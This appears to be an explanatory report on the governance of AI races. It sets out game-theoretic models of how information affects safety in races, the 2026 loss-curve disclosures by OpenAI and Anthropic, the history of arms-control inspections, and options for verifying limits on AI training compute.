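Emery-Xu and colleagues study this in a version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race with two states. As before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

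In this version the better performer doesn't always win, because research depends partly on luck. The better performer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where d is its lead in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88% chance if m is 20.

The model has three information conditions:

- Unknown: neither state knows any capability, including its own.
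- Private: each state knows only its own capability.
- Public: both states know both capabilities.

Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2, the better performer always wins, and each state thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If neither state knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose total safety, because the chance that cutting corners would change the result is too small to justify the danger. If each state knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, since a strong state will probably win even if it is more cautious. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead (up to a maximum of 1), as in the original model. If it were any more cautious, it would lose to a laggard that took no precautions.

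| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if private | Risk of disaster if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge is worse on average here because it makes any close race dangerous, even one between two strong states. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from races in which both states are weak. As capabilities vary more widely, those races become rare faster than close races do. If the range of capabilities doubles to 4, the average risk falls to 23% with public knowledge and to 8% with private knowledge.

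The unknown condition is the safest, but it isn't a realistic policy, because developers can hardly avoid knowing something about their own models.

Luck can change whether public or private knowledge is safer. If two states with the same enmity as before know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. That is 0.1 when m is 20, but total safety when m is 2, because cutting corners then does little to improve a state's chances. If capabilities are private, weak states are slower to become careful as m falls, since each still fears that it is behind. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with slightly lower enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

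Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early in a field, when nobody knows which research will work. In AI, a one-month lead seldom decides who wins a market today, but it might decide much more once AI can do most AI research. If so, publishing progress is safer now than it will be later.

The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so an honest count might have calmed the race. But when the Soviet Union demonstrated real progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme, which had not been a priority,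 and reached orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

The basic model includes only the risk from the winner's technology. When the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, both states generally take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own caution. This version is closer to AI development, where several companies release frontier models.

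### Catching a rival that speeds up

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states can't make agreements. If they could, each would also need information to check whether the other was keeping its promise.

Fudenberg and Koh examine this in an extension of their model, in which two companies keep to a safe speed, g, a fraction of full speed, because each would speed up if the other did. In the extension, a company's new AI models stay hidden for a fixed time, L, until it deploys them. A cheater can develop at full speed during that time while its rival keeps to the safe speed, so it gains a lead of L(1 − g). If g is 0.5 and models stay hidden for a year, the lead is six months of progress at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead.

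In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing was worth 5 times a company's current profit flow and breaking away was worth only 4 times, because the rival responded at once. If models stay hidden for a year, breaking away is worth 4.4 times the profit flow, and it becomes more attractive than pacing once they stay hidden for more than about 3.1 years. If the hazard is 0.11, just above the lower cutoff for pacing, that threshold falls to about six months.

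Below the lower cutoff, companies will not pace, no matter how soon they can see each other's models. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue despite any delay in seeing them, because each company would rather stay safe even if its rival raced.

These delays are probably too generous, because the extension assumes that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. Real developers use unreleased models to speed up their research, so a cheater's lead could grow faster than L(1 − g). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside companies.

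The two models are compatible. Emery-Xu and colleagues show how information affects the precautions of states that are already racing, while Fudenberg and Koh show how it helps companies enforce restraint. Publishing exact capabilities may therefore be dangerous in a close, decisive race with no agreement, but useful once the companies have one. An evaluator could avoid part of the danger by reporting only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit, since a company can respond to cheating without knowing how close its rival is.

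### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share its technology with a laggard that agrees not to race, a bargain Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager studied in 2022. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes such a bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of the weapons race despite having the technical ability to join it, while North Korea, whose enmity is greater, has joined.

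Their payoffs can show how such a bargain would affect each state. Suppose the better performer always wins, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and a rival's success is worth half as much to a state as its own. If both race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If the laggard stays out, the leader can choose total safety, and the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard.

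But total safety would slow the leader so much that the laggard could break its promise and win with a safety level of almost 0.8. To keep the laggard out, the leader must give it benefits worth at least 0.3 on the condition that it keeps its promise. That leaves the leader with 0.7, which is still better than 0.4.

The bargain is harder to make with a bitter enemy. If the laggard thinks the leader's success is as bad as a disaster, the leader must give up 0.8 to secure the laggard's restraint. If the leader feels the same way about the laggard's success, the 0.2 it keeps is exactly what it would get by racing. The leader must also give up more when the laggard is closer behind, because the laggard is then more tempted to break its promise.

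It also matters what the leader shares, because the leader can't take back a method. If sharing a method halves the leader's lead and the laggard then races anyway, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Access to a finished model is safer to offer in exchange for the laggard stopping, since the leader can cut it off. Even then, the leader has to find out whether the laggard has stopped.

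### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually keep this measure of progress secret. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

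OpenAI measured its models' loss on part of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

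*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives the figures behind METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and more than two and a half years at the old one.

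This is a useful warning for regulators, but the new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, progress could slow once the company has caught up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though its author doubts this. Two broader measures of capability show no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that the measures differ because models vary in how well they use the chance to write longer outputs.

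Competitors learned that pretraining still brings large gains. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the record as evidence of this from a company that keeps its models closed. A rival that had moved chips from pretraining to other work now has a reason to move some back, although the curve doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the gains.

Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss alone would miss large gains in capability. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while later stages of training made the models much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability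 scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's curve and its training compute

Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which he called "responding in kind". Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but doubts that it is a sufficient basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

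The two curves don't show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Companies also divide text into pieces differently. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 150 pieces and the other into 200, the second model's loss per piece will be a quarter lower. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Adjusting for this is easy, but a developer could also deliberately worsen its score. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could do this with little harm to the abilities it cares about.

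Anthropic revealed more about its position by including unreleased models in its chart. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) counts three of them, from August, September and November, and reports that the November model scored markedly higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Regulators learned that the best public models were months behind the best private ones. Fudenberg and Koh think this kind of information makes pacing easier to sustain, but a company that was cheating could leave its best model off the chart. Competitors learned that matching Fable 5.2 would not be enough to catch up with Anthropic.

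Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he admitted that publishing this put the company at a competitive disadvantage. He warned that rules covering only models trained with at least 10^26 operations could miss powerful ones, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

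A lower threshold covers more models but is harder to enforce. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips, while one of 10^25 needs about 3,200. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) fears that chips outside any monitoring scheme may already be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement referred to "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more.

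The disclosure suggests to competitors that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Developers that thought they were too far behind to compete may decide they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that belief makes a decisive race more dangerous, whether or not it is correct.

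## Why do rival states so rarely accept inspections, and when have they?

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to publish about their progress. A rival state would want to check such figures itself, but states have seldom let their rivals do that. For most of history they have armed without agreed limits, despite the expense. In 2016 governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspections close enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also show its rival how to defeat that state.

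### How closely must inspectors look?

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two states. The host could secretly build a new weapon. The monitor can respond with war or an arms race, or offer the host a better share of whatever they are disputing if the host stays unarmed. In each period, the host decides whether to try to arm. The monitor always finds out if the host succeeds, but it may not detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

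The host will keep the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from the agreement, meaning how much more the two states get between them than they would if it collapsed.
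- k is the cost to the host of trying to arm for one period.
- W is what the host can expect once it has the weapon.
- V is what the host can expect if the agreement collapses before it has the weapon.

The left side is the most the host can lose by cheating. The monitor can offer a reward of up to S, which the host forfeits if it succeeds in arming or the monitor catches it. The right side is what the host gains by cheating, which is the chance of getting W instead of V, minus the cost of trying.

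Let δ be 0.9, S be 2, k be 0.1 and W − V be 6. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, cheating is worth 0.44 to the host, and a detection probability of 0.16 is enough to deter it. If the chance is 30%, cheating is worth 1.52, and the monitor needs a detection probability of 0.78 to deter it. The table also shows the results if the weapon is worth half as much.

| Chance of arming in one period (λ) | Detection needed if W − V is 6 | Detection needed if W − V is 3 |
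|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

A total ban can be harder to check than a limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a few secret nuclear weapons matter a great deal if the inspected state is supposed to have none, but much less if it is allowed a hundred.

These figures keep S and V fixed as λ changes. Under that simplification, even guaranteed detection would not deter a host whose chance of success was above 35%. In the full model, S and V also depend on how fast the host can arm, and some level of detection short of certainty is always enough to deter the host.

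### How much can the host afford to show?

Both the host and the monitor can cheat on an arms agreement. The monitor's inspectors may find out where the host's defences are weak, and the monitor may then do better by attacking, or by building the right counter-weapons, than by keeping its promises. If only the host had to be deterred from cheating, every arms race could end in an agreement.

In the example, the whole dispute is worth 10 to the two states together. Suppose the host could get about 3 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The agreement must give it at least that much, which leaves the monitor with at most 7. If a war is worth 6 to the monitor without inspections but 7.5 with the information they provide, the monitor will attack no matter what the host offers. The host foresees this, so it won't let the inspectors in.

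An agreement therefore needs inspections that are intrusive enough to deter the host from arming, but harmless enough that the monitor keeps to the deal. Suppose the host can safely accept a detection probability of at most 0.5. If its chance of arming in each period is 10%, the two states can agree on any detection probability between 0.16 and 0.5. If the chance is 30%, they need at least 0.78, which is more than the host can safely accept, so they reach no agreement even though both would be better off with one.

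States can avoid this problem if spies and satellites already provide enough information, because signing then reveals nothing new about the host. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements without inspections when outside observation is good enough, and agreements with inspections when it isn't but the inspections are fairly harmless. They expect no agreement in all other cases.

### Four tests of the model

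After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It couldn't rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. Most of the disputes were over Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

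Saddam had good reason to fear inspections. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

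Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war. Their claim about inspections is more convincing than their claim about the war, because the US government had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, neither of which provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long.

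The same countries failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain and the United States did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty admitted that some British stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if the French found out. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, but competition in other weapons continued.

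The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles in 1964, but they agreed to limit them in 1972 after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other national intelligence instead of inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement's success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute it mainly to changes in the rockets themselves. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its spacecraft and its weapons. By the early 1970s, most of the weapons were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and still stood on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart.

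Both changes probably helped. But Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is more encouraging for AI, because it implies that a country can make its own activities easier to verify. The Soviet Union did so by accident when it put its missiles in silos to protect them from attack.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which were small and mobile enough to hide from satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. It later realised it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have the same rights and might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

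In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed close inspection of a single production plant. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not military secrets. Both governments now thought that letting inspectors in was an acceptable risk.

This is the best evidence for the model, because the same two states went from failure to agreement on the same missiles as they changed their minds about what inspections would reveal. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985, and he may have wanted an agreement enough to accept more exposure than his predecessors would have.

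The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important. But the researchers chose which cases to study, so their results don't show how often fear of inspections prevented an agreement elsewhere.

### How inspectors have limited what they see

A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to increase its share of the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs. Reactors typically need uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and bombs need about 90%, but the same machines can produce either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, therefore wanted access to the halls where linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, were running. The owners objected that an inspector might learn how to build the machines, which could have spread the technology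 that inspections were supposed to control.

The IAEA's model agreement already required the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" (teaching slides, Nuclear Policy 101, 2025), but it didn't settle who could enter the centrifuge halls. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements over access and other matters delayed a common approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, which all had centrifuge technology, began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

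They took two and a half years to find a solution, which Menzel describes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls but could make a limited number of unannounced visits inside. The operator had to admit them within about two hours, which gave it little time to rearrange the pipes and hide what it had been doing.

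*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes the pass-or-fail test that inspectors would use inside the halls. A detector measures radiation from uranium in a pipe and shows only whether the uranium's enrichment is within the permitted range. Inspectors can therefore check for bomb-grade uranium without learning how well the centrifuges work. The six countries also agreed that the same rules should apply to everyone with the technology, so no company had to reveal more than its competitors.

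Even friendly governments found inspections hard to negotiate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment project, but by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate agreement for the plant at Almelo. The centrifuge technology the three governments were protecting had already leaked, through an employee rather than an inspector. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

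The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to protect the secrets of a much larger industry. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on its inspections. The result was managed access, or inspection under negotiated limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the convention. If it refuses to show something, it must try to prove in another way that it is complying.

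The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If inspectors choose 10 of a site's 50 buildings, they have a 20% chance of finding a violation in a single building and a 69% chance of finding one spread over five. So managed access can work well against large violations while leaving most of a site unseen. However, it has never been used in its hardest test, a short-notice inspection that any member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

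For the INF Treaty, American engineers devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a Soviet plant without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that did this by measuring neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their readings differed and inspectors didn't have to open the missiles.

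The INF inspections were easier to accept because they had an end date, and they stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Continued inspections might not have found the missile, but without them the two sides had fewer ways to settle the dispute.

Nuclear warheads are harder to check, because the measurements that would prove a warhead is genuine can also reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, which encloses the detector and its computer in a sealed box. The box shows a green light if the radiation matches that of a genuine warhead and a red light otherwise. The host must be sure that the box leaks no other data, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light.

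*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) mentions another approach, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The host secretly gives the detectors starting counts of 700 and 550, so a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000. The inspector sees only the totals. A fake that adds 400 counts to the first detector brings it to 1,100.

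The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. A set prepared for a fake then has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would give the wrong total. No treaty has yet used either method to confirm that a warhead is real.

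These methods all give the host what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the host can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit works. Human inspectors give the host less control, because it can confiscate their notes but can't erase what they remember. An old camera with a fixed view may be easier to accept than an advanced sensor, since the monitor may not want to explain how its best sensor works.

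### Can a neutral inspector solve the problem?

In principle, an international agency could see everything and report only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the agency to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq shows why a host may not trust an agency to keep its secrets.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this fear into account. It gave the IAEA close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that visits to the bases could have given the United States useful targets and that Iran might have refused any agreement that required such visits.

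In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that inspectors had visited for years. On 28 June Iran announced that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA, according to Georgia Tech. The attackers had long known where the main sites were, so they may have learned little from the inspections. Even so, other governments may now be less willing to let inspectors in.

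### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger business secrets and biodefence work without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

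Business secrets were only one cause of the failure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls. Even perfect protection for trade secrets would not have settled the export dispute, because some developing countries wanted the protocol to give them easier access to foreign biotechnology, while Western governments wanted to keep their export restrictions.

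Chemical companies had secrets too, but their governments still accepted inspections, partly because of the scale of production. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and therefore large plants and stores, but a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from the contents of a vial. Daley notes that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector might have to see a great deal of a vaccine company's work to have even a small chance of catching it making anthrax. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the company would have to reveal a lot for a small increase in τ.

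### Is a data centre more like a battleship or a laboratory?

Vaynman and Volpe explain differences like this with two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

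They studied 24 military technologies and found a fairly consistent pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits, at first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements, and none with good verification |

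States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. But they didn't expect the inspectors to learn much about its defences, and they saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

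Satellites show how a technology can become harder to control. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover America's civilian Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much.

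Vaynman and Volpe judged the features of each technology themselves, and some groups in their study are small. Only two technologies had both few uses and military uses that were easy to distinguish from civilian ones. The pattern is therefore useful for understanding what makes inspections hard, but not for predicting precisely which agreements will fail.

A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI among the technologies that are hardest to control and calls proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting its AI models could reveal secrets about almost anything that uses them. Software for agricultural drones, for example, could, with small changes, guide battlefield drones.

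This argument is strong when applied to a ban on military AI but weaker when applied to a limit on training. An inspector enforcing a limit on all large training runs doesn't need to know whether a model is for farmers or soldiers. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to separate military ones from civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but enormously costly. A limit on frontier training would cost much less, because people could keep using existing models.

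Large data centres are also easy to see. On the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A satellite can find a data centre that large. But a run of 10^25 operations needs only a tenth as much power, and satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or serving customers.

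Training a model also takes much less time than building a battleship. Suppose a battleship takes three years and a training run takes three months. To have a 90% chance of catching either one before it is finished, monitors need a 6% chance of detecting the battleship in any given month but a 54% chance of detecting the training run. Monitors may still be able to count or destroy a finished battleship, but a developer can copy a trained model's weights to other computers.

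The harder problem is that computing clusters have many uses. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who studied its network traffic and workloads could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and how its leading developers organise their work.

Governments could reduce this problem by requiring developers to do large training runs in separate data centres, with no military work or customer data. Inspecting those centres would be more like inspecting nuclear power stations, which reveals fairly little about anything else. Developers would lose some efficiency because they could not move chips freely between training and other work, and they would still have to protect their training methods. Vaynman and Volpe propose a related separation for military AI, which could run on its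 own hardware and isolated networks. They suggest that a group of leading states and companies could enforce such standards, because companies that joined would gain access to valuable government contracts.

A limit on training would miss some progress. Daley notes that models can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. Better methods would also let developers do more with runs below the limit. A treaty would therefore need a way to change the limit without being renegotiated.

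### When is verification good enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, partly because they never agreed on a number.

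Daley emphasises that neither number came from science. Scientists could calculate the chance that a given number of inspections would find a secret test, but politicians had to decide what chance was good enough. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If better instruments could rule out 90 of the other tremors, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%.

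Opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more verification. Drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley describes the argument over whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. Both sides used technical arguments, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

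The same could happen with AI. An opponent of a limit on training could point out that a rival might evade it by splitting a run between many small data centres. This would be a real weakness if such a run could produce a frontier model, but a poor reason to reject the agreement if the run would be slow and easy to notice. Coe and Vaynman think fear of exposure makes these domestic arguments harder to settle, because the rival often cannot accept the inspections that would satisfy the sceptics.

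### Where could the cycle be broken?

Daley thinks these problems would worsen one another in an agreement between the United States and China. Each country fears espionage, so it restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Better technology can speed up this cycle. AI could help a monitor find a forbidden training run in limited data, but the monitor could also use it to combine those data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, and work out when a developer will finish its next model. The host must also consider what future systems might learn from data the monitor has stored. Vaynman expects the use of AI in monitoring to make agreements less likely overall, because each side will keep its systems secret and neither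 can be sure what the other's systems reveal.

States can weaken the cycle by reducing what monitoring reveals. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the host can separate evidence of compliance from its other secrets and check what the monitor has collected and kept. Cryptographic tools may help, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

The two governments could also settle the standard of proof early by agreeing on how large a secret training run the monitor must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly. Daley wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before the negotiators commit, and an independent panel to judge whether a supposed method of cheating would work. Similar work for a complete ban on nuclear tests took scientists two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

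The governments could also choose an agreement that gives them less reason to cheat. Daley's main example would let each country train whatever it liked, as long as it declared large runs in advance and let the other monitor them. A country that broke this rule would gain some surprise, but not a lead over a rival that had stopped training. In the earlier example with λ at 0.3, halving the value of cheating cuts the necessary chance of detection from 0.78 to 0.13. But an agreement that only provides warning also does less good. If the surplus is halved too, the necessary chance falls only to 0.70, so the weaker agreement is hardly easier to enforce.

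Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspections during the INF talks partly because they reviewed what their generals were hiding and found that disclosing much of it would be embarrassing but not dangerous. A simpler first step for American and Chinese officials could be to review the secrets in their own data centres in the same way, which neither government would need the other's permission to do. Once they excluded whatever the other side already knew from spies and satellites, the remaining secrets might be few enough to protect.

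## Can compliance be checked without revealing secrets?

Suppose the United States and China agree that anyone in either country must declare a training run of more than 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic recommends. Inspectors then have to find the chips, learn what they are doing, and confirm that developers ran the work they declared.

On the earlier assumptions, a run of this size takes about 3,200 chips for three months, or 800 chip-years. That is 8% of a year's work for a company with 10,000 chips, but only 0.08% for a company with a million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting, in which a company shows what its chips were used for until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Companies with more chips must therefore keep more exact accounts.

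### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. A register of chips would reveal how many each owner has and where they are, but not what the owner does with them.

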